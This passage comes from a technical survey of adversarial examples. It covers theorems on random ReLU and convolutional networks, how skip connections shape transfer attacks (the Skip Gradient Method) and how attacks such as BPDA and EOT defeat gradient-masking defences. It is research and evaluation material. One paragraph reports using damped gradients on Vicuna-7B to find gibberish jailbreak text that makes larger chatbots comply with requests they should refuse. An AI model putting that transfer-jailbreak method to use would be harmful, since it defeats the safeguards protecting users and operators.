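For networks with several hidden layers, Bartlett and colleagues write the change in the gradient as a sum with one term per layer. Each term is the product of the gradient up to that layer, the units that switched there, and the gradient from there to the output. The difficulty is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions it has to cover. A narrow layer limits that number, because its output has no more dimensions than the layer has units. The proof therefore starts a new grid at each layer that is narrower than all those before it. It shows that, for any fixed depth and wide enough layers, a single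 gradient step with length on the order of ‖x‖/√d flips the sign of the output with high probability.

### Which networks the theorems cover

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) began this line of work. Its theorem requires every layer to be far narrower than the one before. A layer with many more inputs than outputs can still move its output in any direction after ReLU zeroes a large share of those inputs, so the gradient can't fade as the attacker moves. The paper also uses gradient flow, an idealised descent with infinitely small steps, instead of a single step.

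Real networks seldom shrink that fast, and the later papers mostly worked on removing the condition. Bubeck and colleagues removed it for one hidden layer and Bartlett and colleagues for several, but both still needed the width to grow more slowly than exponentially with d. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed that limit too, showing that extremely wide networks are no safer. They proved near-linearity only along the gradient, the direction in which the attacker moves, and this weaker property holds at any width.

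| Fully connected networks | Hidden layers | Width | Activation | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Any fixed number | Each layer far narrower than the last | ReLU | Gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also well above d | Smooth, or ReLU | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed number | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | ReLU | One step |
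| Montanari and Wu | Any fixed number | Any, if it grows with d | Almost any continuous function | One step |

The scale of the input matters for some activations. Montanari and Wu give the example of max(0, t − 1), which is zero until t exceeds 1. If x is much shorter than √d, hardly any weighted sum exceeds 1, so the hidden units output zero and a small perturbation changes nothing, even though the activation has a nonzero slope when t is above 1.

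Image classifiers are mostly convolutional, meaning that a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved, without using the gradient, that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples too. If the activation is odd, so that ψ(−t) = −ψ(t), the network gives x and −x opposite signs. Half of the inputs produced by rotating the vector of channel values (such as red, green and blue) in the same way at every position therefore get each sign. In a high-dimensional space, almost every point lies close to any set that fills half the space, so almost every input has a near neighbour with the opposite sign.

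This holds for odd activations at any depth, and for ReLU at any fixed depth, but the proof doesn't provide a way to find the neighbour. The distance also shrinks only as the number of channels grows. A colour photograph has only three channels, so the theorem has little bearing on ordinary image classifiers.

Daniely and Mehalel supplied the missing search method by proving that, for smooth activations and a fixed depth, one gradient step finds an adversarial example with probability at least 95%. For typical inputs, the distance to that example now shrinks as the total number of input values grows, not just the number of channels. The proof requires each layer to have fewer channels than the one before by a constant factor, but image classifiers usually go from three channels to hundreds.

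### What more layers change

All the gradient-search results hold for a fixed number of layers, so they don't directly say whether a tenth layer brings the boundary closer than a second. For ReLU networks without offsets (constants added to the weighted sums), a result inside the proof by Bartlett and colleagues comes close to settling it. In these networks the output equals the gradient multiplied by the input:

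```
f(x) = ∇f(x) · x
```

The gradient at a given x provably points in a uniformly random direction, however many hidden layers the network has, including none. The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖, is then the length of x's projection onto a random direction. For a d-dimensional input of norm √d, this is typically about 1. Its distribution does not depend on the number of hidden layers, so by this estimate depth does not affect vulnerability.

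Depth affects how reliable the linear estimate is. Bubeck and colleagues tested networks with one to six hidden layers of equal width, using 100 random networks and 100 inputs for each. The smallest multiple of the gradient that flipped the output's sign stayed roughly constant as d and the width grew. With one hidden layer, the sign flipped for every input once both were above 50. The same happened in the deeper networks, but apparently only at larger values of d and the width.

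Adversarial examples disappear in extremely deep random networks. Bartlett and colleagues consider networks with at least d³ very wide layers, where d is the number of input coordinates, and prove that with a probability of at least 90% the output is nearly the same for all inputs of a given length. This happens because each random ReLU layer reduces the angle between any two inputs. Two inputs at right angles are about 71° apart after one layer and 60° apart after two, and after enough layers they produce nearly the same output. No perturbation can then flip the output's sign. This is no use as a defence, because the network gives every input the same answer, and inputs with 10,000 coordinates would require a trillion layers.

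The linear estimate would still place a boundary close to x in such a network, because the gradient's direction is random at any depth. The estimate must therefore fail because the slope changes long before the step is complete. Montanari and Wu describe a possible consequence for a very deep network that gives each answer to a fixed share of inputs. Such a network must have adversarial examples, for the same geometric reason as in Daniely's proof. But random networks become rougher as they get deeper, so a single gradient step would be more likely to miss these examples, even though they would be no rarer.

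### Gradients and the number of inputs

The number of inputs has a much clearer effect than the number of layers. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) calculates how fast the slopes of a newly initialised network shrink as inputs are added.

Standard initialisation gives a unit with d inputs weights of a typical size of 1/√d, to keep signals from growing or dying out as they pass through the layers. The slope along each input is then also about 1/√d. With d slopes of that size, the estimated damage from a sign step is:

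```
ε · d · (1/√d) = ε · √d
```

The slopes would have to shrink as 1/d to keep the damage constant. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted damage proportional to d, because they left out the shrinking weights. A 256 by 256 image has 64 times as many inputs as a 32 by 32 one, so the estimated damage is eight times as large, whereas the older prediction would make it 64 times as large.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same √d growth for nearly every feedforward ReLU network, convolutional or not, assuming that ReLU switches off half of the units independently of the weights. A deeper or wider network has more paths from a pixel to the output, but the weights along them start out smaller, and the two effects cancel exactly. However, average pooling, which replaces neighbouring values with their mean, reduces the gradient, and the theorem doesn't cover skip connections. Starting with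 smaller weights isn't a workable fix, because in a deep network the signal would fade before reaching the output and training would fail.

They then checked whether the growth persists after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks at each size, all with the same number of parameters. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size, but the sum of the absolute slopes grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became easier to attack.

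The extra pixels in this experiment carry no new information, so a network that began by averaging each block of copies would be as robust under L∞ at 256 pixels as at 32. Ordinary training didn't produce such a network. Adversarial training with PGD slowed the growth in vulnerability with image size and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had started to fall.

The slopes were also larger on test images than on training images, and the gap widened as training went on. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, networks may return to the kind of gradients they had before training. If so, the random-weight results would also be relevant to trained networks.

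### From random weights to trained ones

That link is far from proven. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, state that theorems about random networks can't account for adversarial examples in trained ones. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Measurements by Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest that many don't, because the gradient changed far more along their adversarial lines than the theorems allow.

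Adversarial examples for trained networks can still be at distances similar to those predicted for random ones. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8 to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, with the images scaled to a length of 28. For most of the 1,000 test inputs, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units, while the random-network theory puts the distance at around 1. The experiment was small, with 100 units in every hidden layer, and it doesn't show that depth made the networks weaker.

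Theorems about training give more direct evidence. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow on two classes of nearly perpendicular examples. They proved that training ends in a fragile network even though a robust one exists with the same architecture.

The size of the gap is easiest to see with numbers. Take 2,500 training examples in 10,000 dimensions, half in each class, all of length 100 and exactly perpendicular. Three classifiers that label all of them correctly compare as follows:

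| Classifier | Perturbation needed to flip a training example |
|---|---|
| Best possible linear classifier | 2 |
| Hidden-layer network that gradient flow reaches | Of the order of 2 |
| Robust hidden-layer network | More than 24 |

The robust network has one hidden unit for each training example. Each unit responds to its own example, and a negative offset keeps it switched off for all the others, so a slight resemblance to another example has no effect. The best linear classifier has no such threshold. Its score adds the input's resemblance to every example of one class and subtracts its resemblance to every example of the other. An attacker can move an input slightly towards all the examples of the other class and away from those of its own, and the 2,500 effects add up. In the trained network, the same perturbation works on every training example when it is added to examples of one class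 and subtracted from examples of the other.

Once gradient flow classifies all the examples correctly, it tends towards a network that meets the conditions for having the smallest weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In a linear classifier, the smallest such weights also put the boundary as far from the examples as possible. With a hidden layer, they need not. Vardi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every network that meets these conditions is fragile, whatever its width, which is why gradient flow misses the robust network.

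In this setting, the hidden layer makes a far more robust classifier possible, so it isn't the source of the weakness. But ordinary training leaves the network about as fragile as the best classifier without a hidden layer.

The theorem covers only perturbations of training examples, and it requires the training set to be smaller than the number of input features, unless few of the examples end up exactly at the margin. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same perturbation still changed almost all the labels when the training set was much larger than this limit.

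Frei and colleagues removed both restrictions for data that falls into well-separated clusters. With enough examples to cover the clusters, gradient flow trains a network with any number of hidden units to classify new examples accurately. But an attacker can change those classifications with a perturbation much shorter than √d, whereas a robust network with one hidden layer would require a perturbation of the order of √d. The shorter perturbation depends only on the clusters, so an attacker who knows the data can compute it without the network's gradient, and it transfers to any other network trained this way.

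## Skip connections in residual networks

A skip connection adds the input of a layer, or of a short stack of layers, to its output. Kaiming He and colleagues published the best-known family of networks built this way, ResNet, in 2016. Skip connections made it practical to train networks with more than a hundred layers. Transformers also use them. The theorems in the previous section are about networks without skip connections.

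An attacker with access to a residual network can use its gradients to craft adversarial examples that work unusually well against other networks. That doesn't make residual networks themselves easier to fool, and the limited evidence mostly suggests they are harder to fool.

### One gradient, many paths

A residual block takes an input z and returns z + f(z). The layers inside f, usually two or three convolutions, only have to learn a correction to z. Three blocks in a row compute:

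```
z₁ = z₀ + f₁(z₀)
z₂ = z₁ + f₂(z₁)
z₃ = z₂ + f₃(z₂)
```

The slope of each block is 1 + f′, where the 1 comes from the skip and f′ from the correction. The chain rule multiplies the three slopes:

```
dz₃/dz₀ = (1 + f₃′) · (1 + f₂′) · (1 + f₁′)
```

Suppose every z is a single number and every correction has a slope of 0.5. The full gradient is then (1 + 0.5)³, or 3.375. Multiplying out the brackets gives eight products, one for each way of choosing the skip or the correction at each block. Each product is the gradient along one path from the output back to the input.

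| Corrections on the path | Number of paths | Total worth | Total worth with corrections halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.0156 |
| All | 8 | 3.375 | 1.953 |

Without the skips, only the longest path would exist, and the slope would be 0.125. The last column multiplies each correction's slope by 0.5 during the backward pass, which makes the gradient 1.25³, or 1.953. The skip-only path's share of the gradient rises from 30% to 51%, and the longest path's share falls from 3.7% to 0.8%.

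With a single input, this changes nothing for an attacker who keeps only the sign, since both gradients are positive. With many inputs, the slopes along the two paths can have opposite signs. Suppose the skip gives two pixels slopes of 1 and −0.2, and the correction adds −0.5 and 0.6. The full gradient is (0.5, 0.4), so a sign step brightens both pixels. If the attacker multiplies the correction's contribution by 0.2, the gradient becomes (0.9, −0.08), and the step darkens the second pixel.

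### The Skip Gradient Method

In *Skip Connections Matter* (2020), Wu, Wang and colleagues used skip connections to build an attack. They generated adversarial examples on an 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet and tested them on VGG19, an older network without skip connections. When they left out the gradient through the corrections that the last two blocks add to their inputs, the success rate on VGG19 rose from 52.52% to 62.10%.

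The Skip Gradient Method reduces the gradient through the corrections instead of removing it. During the backward pass, the attacker multiplies the gradient by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, each time it goes through a correction. The gradient along a path through k corrections is therefore scaled by γᵏ, while the path through skips alone keeps its full weight. The forward pass stays the same, and the extra computation is negligible.

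The main experiment used 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all the surrogates classified correctly. The attack was ten-step PGD with an L∞ budget of ε = 16/255. One surrogate was a 152-layer ResNet, with γ = 0.2. The other, with γ = 0.5, was DenseNet-201, which has about 30 times as many skip connections. The table gives the share of images that fooled each target.

| Target | ResNet-152, plain PGD | ResNet-152, damped | DenseNet-201, plain PGD | DenseNet-201, damped |
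|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 45.0% | 79.9% | 57.6% | 82.7% |
| SENet-154 | 29.4% | 61.8% | 39.8% | 72.0% |
| Inception V3 | 26.6% | 57.2% | 36.0% | 65.5% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 19.1% | 45.4% | 25.9% | 55.0% |

Stronger damping raised the success rate of attacks transferred from ResNet-152 to Inception V3, from 26.6% with no damping to 44.8% with γ = 0.5 and 57.2% with γ = 0.2. The best value of γ depends mostly on the surrogate and hardly at all on the target, so an attacker can tune it by transferring attacks between two networks of their own, without querying the target.

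The damped direction is no longer the surrogate's true gradient, but the attack still succeeded almost as often on the surrogate, ResNet-152: 99.87% of the time with damping, compared with 99.91% for plain PGD. With a single large step at the same budget, damping raised the success rate from 71.5% to 76.9%. The true gradient is the best direction to follow only close to the original image. In a test of one-step attacks at various budgets, the advantage of damping disappeared below about 2/255.

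Wu and colleagues believe that the skips pass on low-level image features, which different networks share, while the corrections contain more that is specific to one network. The transfer rates fit this account but don't test it directly. They also found that attacks generally transferred better to Inception V3 from surrogates with more skip connections, but those surrogates were also deeper or had a different design. Plain PGD did worse against the shallower VGG19 as the ResNet surrogates got deeper, so similarity between surrogate and target may explain part of the pattern.

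Plain PGD is also a weak baseline for transfer. Two older methods transfer better, though they don't treat skip connections specially. One adds momentum from earlier gradients to each step, and the other randomly transforms the image before computing each gradient. From ResNet-152 to VGG19 they reached 65.4% and 74.0%, so damping beat the better one by about six percentage points, compared with 35 over plain PGD. Adding damping to both methods together, with DenseNet-201 as the surrogate, raised the success rate against Inception-ResNet V2 from 71.1% to 80.5%.

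### Targets with adversarial training

Adversarial training makes transfer harder, though not equally in both directions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested transfer between an ordinary maxout network and an adversarially trained one on MNIST. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the one-step examples made on the ordinary network, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those made on the adversarially trained one. The 19.6% is slightly above the adversarially trained network's 17.9% error rate on examples made with its own gradient, so an attacker without access to that network would have lost nothing by using the ordinary one as a surrogate.

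On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues attacked an Inception V3 trained on adversarial examples from an ensemble of three networks. Damping raised the transfer rate of attacks crafted on ResNet-152 from 12.5% to 31.6%. A competing method that averages gradients over shifted copies of the image reached 45.4% on its own, and the two together reached 52.6%.

The gains were much smaller in later tests against other adversarially trained models. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, report that damping raised the success rate of PGD from 21.3% to 22.4% against one such model and from 8.8% to 11.0% against another. Against a defence that cleans up the image before classifying it, damping raised the rate from 11.8% to 29.5%.

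### Transformers, and a network without skips

The main purpose of the 2024 study was to extend the method to other designs. A transformer block has two skip connections, one around its attention layer, which combines information from different parts of the image, and one around a small feedforward network. A gradient can therefore take four routes through the block. Damping multiplies the gradient by γ² on the route through both parts and by γ on each route through only one. It leaves the gradient unchanged on the route that skips both.

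Inception V3 has no skip connections, but each of its blocks sends the input through parallel branches with one, two or three convolutions. Wang and colleagues multiplied the gradient by γ at every convolution, so the shorter branches contributed relatively more to the gradient. The table shows results for ten-step PGD at ε = 16/255, with and without this damping at γ = 0.6. ViT-B, ConViT-B and TNT-S are vision transformers.

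| Surrogate | VGG16 | SENet-154 | ConViT-B | TNT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.0% → 58.7% | 17.8% → 37.9% | 2.8% → 7.9% | 13.3% → 23.9% |
| ViT-B | 16.3% → 21.0% | 7.6% → 10.7% | 17.1% → 22.7% | 26.0% → 32.6% |
| Inception V3 | 29.7% → 45.4% | 11.8% → 20.1% | 2.1% → 3.6% | 10.0% → 17.2% |

The Inception row fits poorly with the idea that skip connections are the weakness. Damping gained 15.7 percentage points against VGG16 with Inception as the surrogate, which has no skip connections, and only 4.7 with the transformer, which has two in every block. The more likely explanation is that gradients along short paths transfer better than gradients along long ones, and skip connections are a common way for a network to have short paths. A plain chain of layers has only one path, so damping would shrink its whole gradient by the same factor. That does not affect the sign step, so damping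 would make no difference to the attack.

There is also a proof, but only for a residual model with one block and two inputs. It shows that, under certain conditions on the correction, some γ below 1 aligns the attack direction with the direction that leads away from the data at least as well as γ = 1 does. Earlier work had linked that alignment to better transfer.

For transfer between different kinds of network, the choice of surrogate can matter far more than damping. Plain PGD on a ResNet-50 fooled the transformer ConViT-B on 2.8% of images. RFA, a method that changes the surrogate, reached 36.8%, and adding damping raised this to 51.4%.

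Damping also helped with language models. Wang and colleagues used the small open model Vicuna-7B as the surrogate to search for meaningless-looking text that makes a chatbot comply with requests it should refuse. When they optimised one such text for many requests at once, damping raised its success rate on the larger Stable-Vicuna-13B from 10.5% to 48.5%. These are averages of only two runs, and the gains on three other models were smaller, between 4 and 20 percentage points.

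### Are residual networks easier to fool?

High transfer rates don't show whether skip connections make a network itself easier to attack, because they measure attacks on other networks, and PGD already fooled the ResNet and DenseNet surrogates on almost every image. A fair test would directly attack networks that differ only in whether they have skip connections.

In *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey (2020) trained residual networks of various depths on CIFAR-10, then trained the same networks without skip connections. Both versions had the same number of parameters, because skips that simply add the input have no weights. Under the fast gradient sign method, the residual networks were generally more robust once they were deep enough, and they became more robust with more layers. The plain networks did better in two of the wider designs, with depths of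 3 and 4. Cazenavette and colleagues noticed that the residual networks in those two designs had reached zero training loss very early and then stopped changing.

This is only moderate evidence. The deep plain networks were hard to train, so poor training may explain some of the difference. The attack also took only one step, and one-step attacks can badly overstate robustness, as they did for Lee and Chandrakasan's 28-layer network.

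Cazenavette and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect skips to help. They treat the network as one reconstruction problem, with all its layers in a single matrix. The more the matrix's columns resemble each other, the more a small change to the input can disturb the solution. Skip connections fill in empty parts of the matrix and lower the minimum possible resemblance between its columns, but training may not get close to that minimum.

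A calculation for random networks might seem to point the other way. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023), in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, found the distribution of the input slopes in very wide ReLU networks. With L layers and d inputs, each slope is a random number with variance ω^L/d, where

```
without skips:   ω = σ²/2
with skips:      ω = 1 + σ²/2
```

and σ² sets the size of the initial weights. At the usual σ² = 2, ω is 1 without skips and 2 with them. After ten layers the slopes of the residual network are 32 times as large, and so is Kumano and colleagues' upper bound on how far a perturbation can move the output.

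But the larger change in the output doesn't bring the decision boundary closer, because the output itself has grown as well. Even with skip connections, the output of a ReLU network without bias terms equals the gradient multiplied by the input. The output and the gradient therefore both grow 32-fold, and the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary stays the same. So skip connections in random networks seem to matter as little as depth did.

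### Training a robust network

The extra 1 in the formula for ω matters much more to the defender. For training to work, gradients must neither vanish nor explode as they pass through the layers, which in a plain network requires ω to stay close to 1. In ordinary training, carefully chosen initial weights can keep it there, and researchers have trained plain networks with 10,000 layers this way.

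Adversarial training also shrinks the weights, because smaller weights limit the damage from a perturbation. If ω fell to 0.9 in a plain network with 100 layers, the slopes would shrink to about 0.5% of their original size, and the early layers would hardly learn. In a residual network, ω can't fall below 1, however small the weights get. Kumano and colleagues prove that deep, narrow networks without skips are not adversarially trainable even with carefully chosen initial weights, while residual networks are trainable even when the initial weights are not carefully chosen.

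The theorem describes random networks early in training, and making a plain network wider eases the problem, so it doesn't rule out robust plain networks of moderate depth. But it does suggest that robust networks might need skips because, without them, the defender loses a usable gradient before the attacker does. This reason is unrelated to where the networks' decision boundaries lie.

Depth still has drawbacks in networks with skip connections. Kumano and colleagues estimate that after t steps of adversarial training, a network with L layers of width N has a capacity (a measure of how complex a function it can represent) of the order of L − tL²/N. Deeper networks therefore start with more capacity but lose it faster during training, while greater width slows the decline.

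Experiments on trained networks show a similar rise and fall. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks. At a fixed amount of computation, robust accuracy improved as the networks became deeper and narrower, up to a depth-to-width ratio of about 7 to 3, then dropped quickly. Depth here is the number of blocks, and width is a multiple of a base width.

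Huang and colleagues call the view that skip connections improve robustness "well-founded", but they cite only the one-step comparison by Cazenavette and colleagues for it. In most of their own experiments, they keep the skip connection and redesign what surrounds it. In a very large network on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255, a redesigned block raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 56.78% to 60.48%. Under the stronger AutoAttack, their largest complete design scored 56.29%, compared with 52.80% for a standard network with almost twice as many parameters. These gains are useful, but smaller than those from synthetic training images and longer training.

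One of their experiments does test adding a skip. Squeeze-and-excitation is a small module that strengthens some of a block's channels and weakens others, usually improving ordinary accuracy. Under adversarial training, the module lowered accuracy against PGD from 57.49% to 56.87%. With an extra skip connection around the module, accuracy rose to 57.86%. The order was the same under a 40-step attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss: 55.07% without the module, 54.52% with it, and 55.95% with the module and its skip. Huang and colleagues suspect that the module alone suppresses or amplifies some channels too much, and that the skip limits this.

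## Defences that hide the gradient

A defender can also try to deny the attacker a usable gradient. If a defence does only this, the same adversarial examples still fool the model, but a gradient-based search fails to find them. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it makes a model look more robust than it is.

ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted nine papers for 2018 that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical guarantee. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of them relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits each paper had set. The remaining two papers used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

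### How a gradient gets lost

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design. They found three types.

A defence shatters gradients when it makes them nonexistent or incorrect. The cause is usually a non-differentiable step, such as rounding each pixel, saving the image as a JPEG file or applying a discontinuous activation. Numerical errors and differentiable steps with misleading gradients can also shatter gradients. For example, one proposed detector measures how far an input lies from its nearest neighbours. An attacker who follows the gradient of those distances moves relative to the input's current neighbours, but the best adversarial example may have different neighbours.

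Stochastic gradients come from defences that make a random choice each time they run, such as how much to enlarge the image. The attacker computes a gradient for one choice, but the perturbation has to work for whatever choice the defence makes next.

Defences that process the input in a long loop can cause vanishing or exploding gradients. The loop acts like a very deep network without skip connections, so the product of the slopes at each step can become too small or too large to use.

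### A worked example: rounding to the nearest tenth

Many defences put a cleaning step g in front of an ordinary classifier f, so the whole system computes f(g(x)). The cleaned image should still look like the original, so g(x) is close to x. Even if the graph of g is a staircase, its average slope is about 1.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA, takes advantage of this. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass. On the backward pass, the attacker pretends that g returned its input unchanged and so had a slope of exactly 1:

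```
slope of f(g(x)) at x   ≈   slope of f at g(x)
```

Suppose a defence rounds two features to the nearest tenth. The classifier then computes the score 2a − b and answers "yes" if the score is at least 0.75. For the input (0.52, 0.31), the true gradient is zero, because a tiny change to either feature rounds to the same values. BPDA uses the classifier's own slopes, 2 and −1, so the attacker raises a and lowers b. With a step size of 0.02, the attack goes like this:

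| | Input | After rounding | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.52, 0.31) | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.7 | No |
| Step 1 | (0.54, 0.29) | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.7 | No |
| Step 2 | (0.56, 0.27) | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.9 | Yes |

The first step doesn't change the output. The true gradient is zero there, so it gives the attacker no direction for a second step. BPDA uses an approximate gradient that still provides a direction, and the next step moves the input past the edge of the flat region, where the output changes.

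The forward pass has to keep the real rounding. Without it, the attacker would be attacking the undefended classifier, where (0.527, 0.303) already scores 0.751. The real system rounds that input back to (0.5, 0.3) and still outputs "no". Athalye and colleagues found that, against real defences, replacing the non-differentiable step in both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times weaker, or useless.

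Rounding moves the decision boundary a little, and this shift, rather than the zero gradient, makes some inputs harder to attack and others easier. For (0.52, 0.31), it increases the smallest harmful L∞ change from about 0.007 to 0.03. For (0.549, 0.36), it reduces that change from 0.004 to 0.001.

BPDA also works when g doesn't resemble the identity, because the attacker can use any differentiable function that behaves like g, including a neural network trained to imitate it. The resulting gradients are approximate, so the attack usually takes more iterations than an ordinary gradient attack.

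### Averaging and reparameterising

Against a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose the slope of the loss with respect to a pixel is 3 on half the draws and −1 on the other half. The average slope is 1, so brightening the pixel raises the loss on average. A single draw gives the wrong sign half the time, but the average of ten draws has the wrong sign only about 5% of the time.

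One of the nine defences enlarged each image by a random amount and padded it at a random position, giving about 12,500 possible combinations of size and position. Its designers had tested it against attacks on a small fixed set of combinations and considered an attack on many more "computationally impossible". An attacker can sample new combinations at each step instead of trying them all, and Athalye and colleagues used this method to reduce the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

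When a defence runs a long loop, the attacker can sometimes search in a different space. Defense-GAN, another of the nine, uses a generator network G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image of a digit. The defence replaces each input with the closest image G can produce, which it finds by many steps of gradient descent. Differentiating through all those steps gives a poor gradient. Athalye and colleagues instead searched over z for an image G(z) that was close to the original and misclassified, which only requires differentiating through the generator once.

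This search succeeded every time, with perturbations about 1.4 times as large as the undefended classifier needed. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would offer no protection against these images, because the generator can already produce them and the defence would leave them unchanged. The real version finds the closest image only approximately, and the slight shift this causes in the input often undoes the attack. BPDA fooled the real version on 45% of images, which made it the partial break among the seven.

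### Claimed and actual accuracy

| Defence | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Strongest input transformations | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding by replacing each digit's jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp in the backward pass. The network's accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The designers had trained their network against a weaker attack of their own, so it did not learn to resist the stronger one.

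The input transformations included JPEG compression and rebuilding the image from patches of unaltered pictures. Attacks using BPDA, averaging, or both defeated them. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move an image towards more probable images before passing it to the classifier. Its designers had dismissed a full attack as too difficult because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. BPDA avoided these obstacles because it doesn't differentiate through PixelDefend's image-adjustment loop. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust than adversarial training alone.

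### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspect gradient masking. All five rest on the idea that an attacker with more knowledge, more steps or a larger budget should never do worse.

| Result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | The many-step search is getting stuck | How much damage a better search would do |
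| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attack is missing adversarial examples that exist | Whether the cause is the gradient or poor settings, such as too few steps |
| Some inputs survive an attack with no size limit | The attack is failing, because it could have replaced the whole image | How robust the model is to small changes |
| Random sampling succeeds where the gradient attack fails | Adversarial examples are nearby and the gradient missed them | How many more there are |
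| A larger budget brings no more success | The search may be stuck, and certainly is if success falls | Whether the remaining inputs are simply much harder to fool |

Two of these signs were already visible in the papers that proposed the defences. Thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack, but only 67% against adversarial examples made on a different network. An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation fooled the strongest version of Defense-GAN on less than 5% of images.

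The absence of these signs is much weaker evidence than their presence, and Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not cover every case. Random sampling nearly always fails on ordinary networks too, as the experiments with noise showed, so we learn little about a defence when it fails. A black-box attack that estimates slopes from queries is not an independent check on a masked model, because it runs into the same flat regions, as it does on decision trees. Even many failed attacks can't establish that a model is robust, although one successful attack is enough to refute the claim.

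### Zero gradients that nobody intended

Masking can also appear in undefended networks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of classifier to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. They wanted to know whether a dishonest printer could produce ballots with bubbles that look empty but count as votes.

Standard attacks failed on several of the networks. For a 20-layer residual network trained on clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles, the first gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 test images. The task was so easy that the network gave its answers probabilities of almost 1, and the computer's arithmetic couldn't represent the small difference from 1.

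Mahmood and colleagues traced the problem through one image of a mark. The network's last layer gave "filled" a score of 49.218 and "blank" a score of −48.582. Converting the scores to probabilities gives:

```
probability of "blank" = e^−48.582 / (e^49.218 + e^−48.582) ≈ 3 × 10^−43
```

The 32-bit format loses precision below about 10^−38, and the computation returned zero, so the probabilities were exactly 1 and 0. The slope of the cross-entropy along each score is the predicted probability minus the correct one, so here both slopes are zero (1 − 1 and 0 − 0). Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives from the earlier layers by these zeros, which makes the input gradient zero. A similar-looking image with scores of 18.516 and −18.059 still produced a nonzero gradient.

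The solution was to change the loss. AutoAttack's rescaled loss divides by a gap that involves the third-highest score, but a ballot reader has only two labels. Mahmood and colleagues dropped the division and used the plain difference between the two scores, whose slopes are 1 and −1 however confident the network is. They then compared the two losses in the same attack, APGD:

| Residual network trained on | Loss | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 32/255 | ε = 255/255 |
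|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles | Score difference | 100% | 100% | 92.1% | 0% |
| Clear and ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| Clear and ambiguous marks | Score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At ε = 255/255 the attacker can give every pixel any value, so the attack must have been broken to produce the 100% in the last column. When the attack worked, the network trained on clear bubbles still resisted small changes. The network trained on both kinds of marks was fooled on every image even at the smallest budget, but masking had hidden this. Gradient masking can therefore occur in both robust and fragile models.

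In the same study, the linear support vector machine trained on both kinds of marks kept an accuracy of about 50% from ε = 4/255 to 32/255 under either loss. The gradient was fine, although a plateau like this can look like a sign of a stuck search. The attack had fooled the model on all the blank bubbles at the smallest budget, but did not succeed on the filled ones until 64/255.

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues' search stalled on overconfident PDF detectors. This was much the same problem as the masking in undefended classifiers that Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to observe. The newer study adds a precise account of the arithmetic and measures how often the problem occurs. Masking probably affects other easy tasks on which networks reach extreme confidence.

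### Compression as a purifier

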